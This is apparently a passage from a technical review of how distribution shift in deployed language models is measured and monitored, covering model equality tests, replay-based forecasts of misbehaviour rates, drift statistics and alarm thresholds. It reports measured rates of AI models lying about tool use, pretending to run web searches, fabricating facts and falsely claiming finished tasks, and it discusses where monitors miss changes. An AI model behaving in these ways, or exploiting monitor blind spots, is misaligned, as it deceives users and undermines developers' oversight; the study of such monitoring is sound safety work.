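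The total variation was 0.586, so an ideal classifier could identify the program behind a single story about 79% of the time. About half of the distance came from stories with a token that one program had cut off, for which the KL estimate is infinite. Noise explains very little of the distance, since token probabilities varied by only about 0.03% between replays.

The result depended heavily on the settings.

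| Setting | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Story, top 20 tokens, batches of 512 | 0.586 |
| Coding task instead of a story | 0.37 |
| Top 5 tokens | 0.86 |
| Top 100 tokens | 0.45 |
| Same stories, scored in batches of 256 | 0.363 |
| Same stories, scored in batches of 1,024 | 0.423 |
| Scored with the programs' built-in function | 0.550 |

The two rescored values are not exactly total variation distances, because the stories still came from batches of 512. Code probably differed less because the model is more certain of each token when it writes code. SGLang's built-in scoring function is unreliable because it computes probabilities differently from how SGLang generates text. It scored 37% of the stories SGLang had written as having zero probability.

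A monitor that measured P and Q at different batch sizes could therefore report a large shift when the weights had not changed. The distance between full texts can also be large while the refusal rate stays the same, because two stories that differ by one adjective count as different outcomes. A distance of 0.586 therefore does not mean that the model behaves much worse on one program, and it limits the change in failure rate only to 58.6 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. The distance between labels is more informative for safety monitoring, while the full-text distance is better suited to checking whether a new serving setup reproduces the old one.

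### Model equality testing

Many services return only text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a two-sample test for these services, based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They send the same prompts to a reference model and to the service being checked. The MMD kernel scores two responses to the same prompt by how many positions match. A service fails the test if responses match more often within the two samples than between them.

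The main experiments used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with responses capped at 50 tokens. With ten responses per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though none of the prompts involved code. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per check, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

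On a coding benchmark, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between services. Some pairs of services were far apart but had similarly low accuracy, because there are many ways to get a coding problem wrong.

The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. The kernel may be part of the reason, since it compares how often each token occurs at each position and ignores which tokens occur together. Price and colleagues report that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the test less effective against subtle substitutions, such as lowering numerical precision or replacing the model only part of the time.

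*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how well different tests detect small changes to a model, using 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. Each test's score is the probability that it gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The MMD test scored 0.670, comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and the paper's own test scored 0.915.

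### Cheaper tests for frequent use

That test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. It then uses a permutation test to compare the average log probabilities from two periods. This works because fine-tuning or quantization usually alters all of a model's weights, which affects its response to almost any prompt. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

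The researchers checked 189 services hourly for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, but had no way to confirm them. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method also requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

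In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues removed that requirement by using "border inputs", prompts where the top two candidates for the response's first token are almost tied. If the tokens' scores differ by d, the model picks the leading one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. An exact tie gives each token a 50% chance. A gap of 0.05 raises the leading token's chance to 99.3% at T = 0.01, but only to 51.2% at T = 1. At low temperature, a tiny change in the model can therefore turn a varied response into a constant one. To find border inputs, the researchers sent random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that produced more than one response. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that need only text.

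Border inputs are specific to one model, so the monitor may have to find new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every service. *AgentProv* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents by recording which tool the model chooses in each of several fixed situations. Its kernel is 1 when two records match in both situation and tool, and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD is therefore found by taking the difference between the two samples in the share of records with each combination of situation and tool, then summing the squares of these differences.

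These tests are more sensitive than most safety decisions require. One step of fine-tuning can trigger the log-probability test, and a changed response to "x" doesn't show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. A developer already knows about its own planned updates, so the tests are most useful for catching faults and for companies that build on another provider's model.

Comparing outputs also can't show which part of the system changed. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves that adjusting token scores while the model runs can reproduce any output distribution that uses only tokens the original model could produce. The same outputs could therefore come from new weights or from old weights with a new filter, and an outsider who sees only the outputs can't tell which. The developer can find out by restoring the old version of one component at a time and rerunning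 the fixed prompts.

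## Evidence that measured shift predicts changed behaviour

The limits derived earlier show how far a failure rate could rise when P and Q are a given distance apart, but only experiments can show whether larger distances go with larger rises. An ideal experiment would keep the model fixed and, in many cases, measure both the distance between reference and deployment data and the change in failure rate. Two 2026 studies of chatbots each do part of this.

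### Testing fine-tuned models on unfamiliar prompts

Seegmiller and Preum measured the distances. They built 27 training sets from the public WildChat conversations and fine-tuned three small open models on each, which gave 81 models. They tested each model on prompts from a later month, a different region or a different group of users, with users grouped by when they first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won.

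| Shift | Settings | MAUVE | Perplexity score | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | 64 | 0.54 | 0.0100 | 44% | 37% |
| Between user groups | 56 | 0.61 | 0.0075 | 87% | 2% |
| Between regions | 72 | 0.05 | 0.0186 | 88% | 1% |
| Random splits | 72 | 0.96 | 0.0086 | not reported | not reported |

Lower MAUVE scores and higher perplexity indicate more shift. The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the average of the three loss rates, so it doesn't mean the answers became 73% worse.

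As more months separate the training data from the test prompts, the average MAUVE score falls, indicating greater shift, and the average loss rate rises. The effect is small. The models with older training data lost 44% of these comparisons, whereas two equally good models would each have lost about 41%.

The pattern does not hold across the three kinds of shift. User groups show the least shift on all four measures that Seegmiller and Preum used, but their loss rate is almost as high as that for regions. The choice of oracle probably explains part of this. For user groups and regions, the oracle's training prompts all came from the group or region in the test. For time, they came from every month up to and including the test month, so an oracle for the sixth month drew only about a sixth of its prompts from that month. This gave it less of an advantage, so the loss rates for time are not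 comparable with those for user groups and regions. For models trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California, MAUVE was 0.54, the same as the average over time, but the loss rate was 77%.

An 87% loss rate is also surprisingly high for a model compared with a copy of itself trained on 10,000 different prompts. Near-duplicate prompts may have contributed. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly with small changes. They removed exact repeats and kept the oracle's training prompts separate from the test prompts, but versions of the same template could still have ended up in both sets. The oracle would then have been trained on prompts very close to those in the test. Assigning all of each user's prompts to either training or testing would show how much this matters.

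Shifts that were large by MAUVE were small by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. By perplexity, the shift between user groups was smaller than the shift between random splits. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models had seen so much text in pretraining that few prompts were hard to predict. (The scores must be on a transformed scale, since perplexity as they define it is never below 1.) A monitor that relied on perplexity would have missed the shift between user groups, where the loss rate was 87%.

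The study is limited as evidence about pre-release tests because its reference distribution P is the training data, not the test data. Its loss rate also compares two models, whereas a developer wants to know R_Q − R_P for a single model. If later prompts are harder for both models, each model's failure rate rises but the loss rate may not. The results show that training a small model on prompts like the ones it will receive helps, but not how much an existing test score changes at a given MAUVE score.

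### Forecasting behaviour by replaying conversations

Williams and colleagues measured changes in behaviour directly, but they did not compute a distance between the old and new conversations. They had a new OpenAI model write the next reply in conversations from its predecessor's deployment, and graders counted 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. The researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts and compared them with the rates in real use after release. They express errors as factors, so a forecast of half or double the true rate is an error of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across several releases.

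A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the old ones took place, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment with GPT-5.4. For each behaviour,

forecast / actual = (forecast / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / actual).

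The first factor on the right isolates the input shift by comparing the same model in the same simulated environment on old and new conversations. The second isolates the effect of imperfect replay by comparing simulated and real replies to conversations from the same period. The two effects can partly or fully cancel. For example, if the change in conversations alone would make a forecast twice the true value and the imperfect replay alone would make it half the true value, the forecast is correct.

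The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", the pretended web searches described earlier. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect replay, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the imperfect replay must account for a factor of at least 8 in this error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the one in production, which they have since fixed.

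The change in conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic in December 2025 and January 2026 to GPT-5.4's traffic in March 2026 altered GPT-5.4's simulated rates by a factor of 2.5 at most. This is the best available evidence on how much an ordinary input shift changes a large chatbot's behaviour. But nobody computed MAUVE, PSI or any other distance between the two sets of conversations, so we don't know whether one would have predicted which rates changed. A rise from 100 to 250 cases per 100,000 can come from a change in 0.15% of conversations, which most monitors would miss.

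The researchers also compared the forecasts with a simple guess that each behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
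| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was closer than the guess for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and a preregistered test found no overall advantage (p = 0.66). It was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and actual rates, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. The correlation is high mostly because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, their published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the guess that nothing would change.

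OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates. These biases appear even when GPT-5.4 replays its own traffic, so a change in users can't be the cause.

Behaviour rates also changed while a model was in service, typically by more than they changed between successive models. But for the quarter of behaviours that varied most, the change between models was larger. A developer who tests only new releases would therefore miss many moderate changes, and one who monitors only changes in user traffic would miss some of the largest.

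### Replaying older public conversations

WildChat tests a much larger shift. Its conversations are two to three years older than the traffic Williams and colleagues wanted to predict, and they come from people who agreed to have them published. Replaying 100,000 of them for each model gave an average error of 2.44 times, compared with 1.75 times for recent traffic. The forecasts from WildChat were still right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

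Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. The correlation between the WildChat and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. To check whether the forecasts reflected differences between models, they ranked the models separately for each behaviour. The average rank correlation between the WildChat and real rates was 0.57.

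The forecasts were worst for six agentic behaviours, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains few agentic tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have only one or two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors for these six behaviours were about 37 times as large as for the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment behaviours, which include these six. A few forecasts close to zero may have inflated the factor of 37. The forecasts for the agentic behaviours were also significantly worse on a separate statistical score, so the difference is probably real, but the factor of 37 is not a reliable measure of its size.

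This result fits the idea that forecasts get worse as the reference data become less like deployment. It also shows the weakness of a single overall distance. WildChat might be only moderately far from current ChatGPT traffic, because most of that traffic is still ordinary conversation, yet contain almost none of the situations in which a model can lie about its tools.

### Detectors of AI-written text

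*Detecting the Machine* compares several distances on the same data. The researchers fine-tuned five detectors to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones, then tested them on answers from five other language models. They measured how far each new model's answers were from ChatGPT's in an embedding, using a Gaussian approximation. They also measured each detector's drop in AUROC, the probability that it scores a random machine-written text above a random human one (0.5 is chance).

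If distance predicted harm, the correlation between the distance and the drop would be positive. All six correlations were negative.

| Distance | HC3 (questions in five domains) | ELI5 (Reddit questions) |
|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P) | −0.30 | −0.44 |
| Wasserstein-2 | −0.37 | −0.32 |
| Fréchet | −0.37 | −0.32 |

Only the correlation of −0.44 is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.027), and even that is doubtful because the p-value is calculated as if all the data points were independent. Each correlation uses 25 pairs of a detector and a language model, but there are only five different distances, each repeated for five detectors. With five independent points, only a perfect rank correlation would be significant.

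The choice of distance did not change the direction of the result. Wasserstein-2 and Fréchet gave identical correlations because one is the square of the other for Gaussians. KL ranked the language models differently, as the HC3 results for the BERT detector show.

| Language model | KL(Q‖P) | Wasserstein-2 | Drop in BERT's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.033 |
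| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.006 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.11 | 0.82 | −0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.02 | 0.81 | 0.023 |

Llama 3.1 is by far the furthest model from ChatGPT by KL, but the third furthest by Wasserstein-2. A developer who could retest the detector on only one new model would choose Llama 3.1 using KL and TinyLlama using Wasserstein-2. Both choices would be wrong, because BERT did worst on the smaller Qwen model, which is one of the two closest to ChatGPT.

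A plausible reason for the negative correlations is that a detector has to separate machine-written text from human text, so its performance depends on how far a new model's answers are from human writing. A model can differ from ChatGPT in ways that make its answers easier to detect.

In the study's largest failure, the DeBERTa detector's AUROC on the Reddit questions was between 0.50 and 0.61, whichever of the five language models wrote the answers. In a later experiment on the same questions, the detector gave human answers an average probability of 0.85 of being machine-written, compared with 0.23 on HC3. The distances compared only machine-written texts, so they didn't measure the change in the human texts.

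### Results from other kinds of model

Studies of other systems have found positive correlations between measured shift and changed behaviour, but the correlations vary widely in size. *TabMF* (2026) compares embeddings of whole datasets on nine tabular prediction tasks. The rank correlation between the embedding distance and the published drop in accuracy was 0.93 for the best method and 0.85 for the strongest baseline. With only nine tasks, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.97, and the paper cautions against ranking the methods on so few tasks.

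*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) has far more data, with 150 to 302 cases in each comparison. It measures energy distance for climate emulators, fast machine-learning substitutes for parts of a climate model. The correlation between this distance and the increase in error ranged from 0.21 to 0.57, depending on the region, season and physical process. Even at 0.57, the distance explains only about a third of the variation in that increase.

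A distance can also track one cause of failure and miss another. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025), a learned traffic-light controller let fewer vehicles through as the distribution of traffic across signal phases moved away from its training data. A second experiment kept that distribution fixed and varied the total number of vehicles. The controller performed best near the training volume of about 4,000 vehicles and worse with more or fewer, but the distance was not designed to measure changes in volume.

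One remedy is to give more weight to the features that the model relies on. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines an effective divergence,

D_eff = Σ φ_j D_j,

where D_j is the divergence of feature j and φ_j is its share of the model's total feature importance. A shift in a feature with no importance then counts for nothing. But the sum uses one feature at a time, so it misses new combinations of features, and it still can't distinguish helpful shifts from harmful ones.

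*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes this last problem as a difference between unsigned and signed quantities, since a distance is never negative but accuracy can rise or fall. Its experiments include benign shifts in data on incomes and on hospital readmissions of diabetes patients. The paper proposes using a distance-like signal only to confirm that a shift has occurred, and a separate estimate of the change in accuracy to decide whether the shift is harmful.

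Correct drift alarms don't guarantee a better model. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studies models that keep learning from a stream of data while a detector watches for drift. The number of correct alarms was significantly correlated with the model's error in 14 of 29 combinations of model, detector and data, and in 12 of those 14, more correct alarms went with higher error. The paper presents this as evidence that too many correct alarms can harm a model. A correlation can't establish that the alarms caused the error, and this result was more sensitive than the paper's others to the definition of a correct alarm.

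### Estimating accuracy without labels

Because the distance between distributions does not reliably predict harm, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy in deployment directly from unlabelled data. One method is to reweight old test results, as described earlier. Leest and colleagues list several others and note that such methods commonly assume that the correct output for each input has not changed.

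The simplest of these uses the model's confidence. If a classifier is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 95%, and its confidence matches its accuracy at every other level too, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. For example, if it is 95% confident about half the prompts and 70% confident about the rest, its expected accuracy is 82.5%. But a shift can lower accuracy without lowering confidence, as *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out.

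Rare classes make calibration harder. Suppose a safety classifier labels 99% of prompts safe and is correct on 95% of those, but is correct on only 60% of the prompts it labels dangerous. A single correction that matches average confidence to overall accuracy, about 94.7%, could leave the classifier far too confident in its dangerous labels. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate each class separately. This lets MOVAL, their tool, also estimate measures such as the F1 score, which depend heavily on the rare class.

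Another approach counts how often two models disagree. When they give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so

error rate of model 1 + error rate of model 2 ≥ disagreement rate.

If two models disagree on 20% of cases, at least one has an error rate of 10% or more. High agreement does not guarantee low error, because both models can make the same mistake. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* warns that agreement can even increase while the predictions are consistently wrong. Its method combines the specialized model with a more broadly trained one, which is less likely to make the same mistakes.

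*ODD* (2025) also builds on disagreement, and explains that theoretical divergence bounds are hard to turn into accuracy estimates because the divergences are hard to estimate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement to raise an alarm only when performance has probably fallen. It criticizes detectors that look for any shift, because they give false alarms when the shift is harmless.

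A developer with labelled data from many past shifts can instead learn how shift relates to accuracy. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes a method in which the developer records a summary of the shift and the model's true accuracy for each past dataset, then trains a second model to predict accuracy from the summary. The summary can include a distance, and the developer can learn from the past data how much that distance matters for this particular system. The prediction's reliability depends on how closely the next shift resembles the earlier ones.

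Measured shift can predict changed behaviour well in ordinary classifiers. *Suitability Filter* (2025) combines several signals from a classifier's outputs to test whether its accuracy on unlabelled data has fallen by more than a chosen margin. In 29,000 experiments on realistic shifts, one of its best results was on satellite images, where the test detected every fall in accuracy of more than 3%.

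This is harder for chatbots, because many prompts have no single right answer and the failures that matter most are rare. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates language models' confidence without labels and tests the result on mathematics problems in languages absent from the calibration data. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8 percentage points, compared with 14 for raw token probabilities. An accuracy estimate based on average confidence could therefore be off by up to 8 points. That may be good enough to notice a collapse in mathematical ability, but it is too imprecise to detect a failure as rare as calculator hacking, which occurred in only 0.035% of GPT-5.4's responses.

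## Setting alarm thresholds

Banks usually judge PSI by fixed cut-offs. A value below 0.10 counts as "little change", 0.10 to 0.25 as "moderate change", and above 0.25 as "significant change" that requires action. Alibaba Cloud's software documentation page *population stability index* gives the same bands. Yurdakul and Naranjo object in *Statistical properties of the population stability index* that people use these cut-offs without reference to error rates. The cut-offs also vary between authors. Sudjianto and Burakov would recalibrate a model at a PSI of 0.12, which is a moderate change under the usual bands.

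### Why fixed cut-offs fail

Even with no shift, PSI averages about (bins − 1)(1/n + 1/m) for samples of n and m cases. With ten bins and two samples of 100 prompts, that is 0.18, which counts as a moderate change under the usual bands. By chance alone, PSI exceeds 0.10 in about 83% of such comparisons and 0.25 in about 19%.

With 1,000 prompts in each sample, the average PSI when there is no shift falls to 0.018, and PSI exceeds 0.10 by chance only about once in ten million comparisons. But if the true PSI is 0.05, a monitor with that cut-off raises an alarm only about 8% of the time. A threshold suited to these sample sizes would detect the same shift about 96% of the time.

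### The calibrated rule

Yurdakul and Naranjo worked out how PSI varies when there is no shift. The difference between the two samples' shares of a bin then has a variance proportional to 1/n + 1/m, and PSI is roughly a weighted sum of the squared differences. Dividing PSI by 1/n + 1/m therefore removes the effect of sample size. The result,

nm/(n + m) × PSI,

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (bins − 1) degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of that many squared independent standard normal variables. The number is one less than the number of bins because the shares must add up to 1.

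For ten bins, a chi-square variable exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time, so the monitor should raise an alarm when PSI exceeds 16.9 × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes. That threshold is 0.34 for two samples of 100 and 0.034 for two samples of 1,000. It is close to the traditional thresholds in two cases: 0.10 for samples of 200 and 1,000, and 0.25 for samples of 100 and 200.

The approximation needs about five expected cases in every bin. In simulations with five categories, Ba found a false alarm rate of 5.8% when each sample had 100 cases and 4.9% to 5.1% when each had 500 or more.

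A simpler formula, m × PSI, applies when the developer knows the reference distribution exactly. Using it when both distributions are estimated makes the statistic (n + m)/n times too large. With five categories and samples of equal size, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 31%, which Ba's simulations confirm. If the reference sample is ten times as large as the deployment sample, the rate is only about 7%, but if it is half as large, the rate is about 53%. (Ba gives about 18% for both of the unequal pairs in the simulations, but the formula gives that figure only when the reference sample is the larger one.)

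### KL and Jensen–Shannon

Karasan and Hekimoğlu derived the corresponding rules for two other measures. The KL threshold is half the PSI threshold, and the Jensen–Shannon threshold is an eighth of it. They then drew pairs of samples from normal distributions that were either identical or had means a quarter of a standard deviation apart. These were the results with 200 cases in each sample and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%:

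| Measure | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 5.6% | 32% |
| KL | 6.1% | 32% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 4.3% | 27% |

Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend Jensen–Shannon when false alarms are a major concern. But raising any test's threshold lowers both its false alarm rate and its power. By the chi-square approximation, raising the PSI threshold until its false alarm rate matched Jensen–Shannon's 4.3% would cut its power to about 28%, nearly the same as Jensen–Shannon's. Karasan and Hekimoğlu acknowledge that Jensen–Shannon may raise fewer alarms partly because its statistic converges slowly to the chi-square distribution. With 1,000 cases in each sample, all three measures detected the shift about 96.5% of the time. In small samples, a permutation test would give all three about the same false alarm rate, so this experiment is a weak reason to prefer one measure.

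### How much data a test needs

With ten bins, the calibrated rule has 90% power when nm/(n + m) times the true PSI is about 19.8. Detecting a PSI of 0.05 with that power takes about 800 prompts in each sample, and 0.02 takes about 2,000. Since nm/(n + m) is always smaller than the reference sample size n, a reference sample of 300 prompts can't give 90% power against a PSI of 0.05, however much deployment traffic the developer collects.

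Ba also points out that a large deployment sample can't make up for a small reference sample, but uses a different planning formula. In one example, a bank has 5,000 reference prompts and wants 90% power to detect a KL divergence of 0.015 across five categories. The bank needs 2,418 deployment prompts under Ba's formula, but only about 570 under the chi-square rule. Ba's formula is stricter because it requires a confidence interval for the divergence to exclude zero.

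Ba's simulated power figures are also doubtful. Ba simulated the G-test, a likelihood-ratio test nearly equivalent to the calibrated PSI rule, with 1,000 cases in each sample, five categories and a KL divergence of 0.02. The paper reports that the test detected 69% of shifts, but the chi-square theory in the same paper implies about 96%.

After a test finds a shift, a breakdown by category can help locate it. In another of Ba's examples, balance inquiries to a bank's chatbot rise from 25% to 33% of prompts from one week to the next, with 5,000 prompts in each sample. The PSI is only 0.036, but the calibrated statistic is about 91, far above the threshold of 9.5. Each category's contribution to the G-test is O ln(O/E), summed over the two samples, where O is the observed count and E is the count expected if nothing had changed. Balance inquiries contribute 61% of the total. Ba suggests reporting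 any category that contributes more than twice an equal share, or 40% when there are five categories.

When the samples are of equal size, no category's contribution can be negative, so the sign doesn't show whether the category grew or shrank, although Ba treats it as if it does. Billing questions fell from 18% to 15% of prompts and still contribute a positive 15%. A developer has to compare the shares to see the direction.

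### A minimum size of shift

Ba argues that the traditional cut-offs are misleading in this example because, under them, a PSI of 0.036 counts as little change. The test shows that the shift is real, but not that it is large enough to matter. Calibration doesn't solve the earlier problem with large samples. With ten equally common categories and 100,000 prompts in each sample, the calibrated test has about a 96% chance of flagging a move of half a percentage point of traffic from one category to another, which is a PSI of only 0.0005.

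A developer can instead choose a minimum PSI and test whether the true PSI exceeds it. When the true PSI equals that minimum, the statistic follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables whose means are not all zero. This gives a higher threshold. The table shows thresholds for ten bins, a 5% false alarm rate and a minimum PSI of 0.02.

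| Prompts in each sample | Average PSI with no shift | Threshold for any shift | Threshold for a PSI above 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | 0.029 |
| 100,000 | 0.00018 | 0.00034 | 0.022 |

The developer can set the minimum based on the rise in failures it is willing to tolerate. In the earlier example with five levels of difficulty, the failure rate has a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points across levels, and an input shift can raise the overall rate by at most √χ² times that standard deviation. A rise of half a percentage point therefore requires a chi-square divergence of at least 0.016. PSI is close to chi-square for small shifts spread over common categories, but a developer worried about a rare category should set the minimum on chi-square itself.

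### Estimating the noise floor

These thresholds allow only for sampling noise, but real traffic also varies from week to week. Suppose the true share of prompts with a pasted document averages 10%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point across ordinary weeks. With 100,000 prompts a week, sampling noise is about a tenth as large. A standard 5% test comparing two ordinary weeks would raise an alarm about 85% of the time.

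Comparing reference samples with one another shows how large a distance is normal. For example, a developer could set aside one reference sample and measure its distance from samples taken in 19 other ordinary weeks, using the same number of prompts each time. If the next week is also ordinary, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being further away than all 19, so an alarm that goes off only when this happens has a false alarm rate of 5%. A 1% rate requires 99 ordinary weeks.

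Setting the threshold from the distances between weeks of prompts works for any distance measure, including MAUVE and Wasserstein, and needs no formula. Splitting one week's prompts at random would measure only sampling noise and miss the ordinary variation between weeks. Comparing all 20 weeks with one another gives 190 distances, but they are far from independent, so the largest few are a less reliable guide than they would be among 190 independent distances.

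### Checking every day

If each of T independent tests has a false alarm rate α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^T. At 5% per test, this is 79% after 30 daily tests and 93% after 52 weekly ones. A year of daily tests produces about 18 false alarms on average. In practice the tests are not independent, because they share a reference sample, and an unrepresentative one can cause false alarms day after day.

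The simplest correction for repeated testing divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, each daily test gets a rate of 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. With ten bins and 1,000 prompts in each sample, this raises the PSI threshold from 0.034 to 0.066. The chance of detecting a true PSI of 0.05 on any one day then falls from 96% to about 50%. Sequential methods lose less power because they combine evidence across days.

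### CUSUM

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far each day's result lies above normal. Let z_t be the day's result in standard deviations from the reference value. The total starts at zero and follows

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k).

The allowance k is usually half the shift the developer wants to detect. Subtracting it from each day's result keeps the total near zero on ordinary days, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a limit h. Suppose k = 0.5, h = 5, and the results over six days are 0.4, 1.6, 0.9, 2.1, 1.3 and 1.8. The total goes 0, 1.1, 1.5, 3.1, 3.9 and 5.2, so the alarm comes on the sixth day, although no single day was extreme.

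With these settings and independent, normally distributed results, a false alarm occurs about once every 940 days. If the share of prompts with documents rises from 10% to 11%, at 1,000 prompts a day, CUSUM detects the rise after about 10 days on average. Testing each day separately, with the same average time between false alarms, takes about 46 days. For a sudden jump to 15%, testing each day separately is slightly faster because it usually detects the jump on the first day.

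Saeed and colleagues ran CUSUM on streams of 200 familiar items followed by 200 that included shifted ones. When all 200 later items came from a new domain, CUSUM on the distance between embeddings detected the change in 97–98% of streams, after about 12 items. It missed nearly all the changes in class frequency described earlier, because each item still looked familiar.

On new streams without a shift, the 12 combinations of model and detector gave false alarm rates of 2% to 10%, compared with a target of at most 5%. Saeed and colleagues conclude that their calibration was somewhat optimistic. But the rates average about 5%, and much of the spread could be chance.

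### Betting against the null hypothesis

CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms, so it will eventually raise one. A betting test can instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new prompt at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed.

Suppose 10% of reference prompts contain a document, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 15%. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 when a prompt contains a document, and by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 when it does not. If the share is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the expected score stays at 1. Because the score is also never negative, Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 20 to 1/20, or 5%. The developer can therefore check after every prompt, indefinitely, and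 raise an alarm when the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

If the true share is 15%, the logarithm of the stake grows by 0.0122 per prompt on average, and the alarm comes after roughly 245 prompts. If the true share is 12%, the stake tends to shrink, because a bet on 15% is too aggressive. Splitting the initial stake between bets on several shares avoids this but makes detection slightly slower.

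A long period without shift delays detection of a later one. After 10,000 prompts with no shift, the stake is typically around e^(−109). If the share then rises to 15%, the stake takes about 9,000 more prompts to reach 20. One solution is to reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The logarithm of the stake then follows a form of CUSUM, and the monitor again controls only the average time between false alarms.

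### Conformal martingales and WATCH

The last example assumes that the developer knows the reference share exactly. A conformal test martingale needs no such number. (A martingale is a quantity that is expected to stay the same at the next step, like the stake in a fair bet.) It works as follows:

1. Give each new prompt a strangeness score, such as its distance from the nearest reference prompts.
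2. Rank the score among all the scores so far. The share of scores at least as high is the prompt's p-value, with ties broken at random.
3. Multiply the stake by a function of the p-value that rewards small values and averages 1 if p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One choice is 1/(2√p), which gives 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.5 for a p-value of 1.
4. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

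If the prompts are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the p-values are independent and evenly spread, so the 5% limit holds. Two p-values of 0.01 at the start would raise the stake to 25. A gradual shift is harder to detect because each strange prompt is added to the ranking and makes later ones look more normal.

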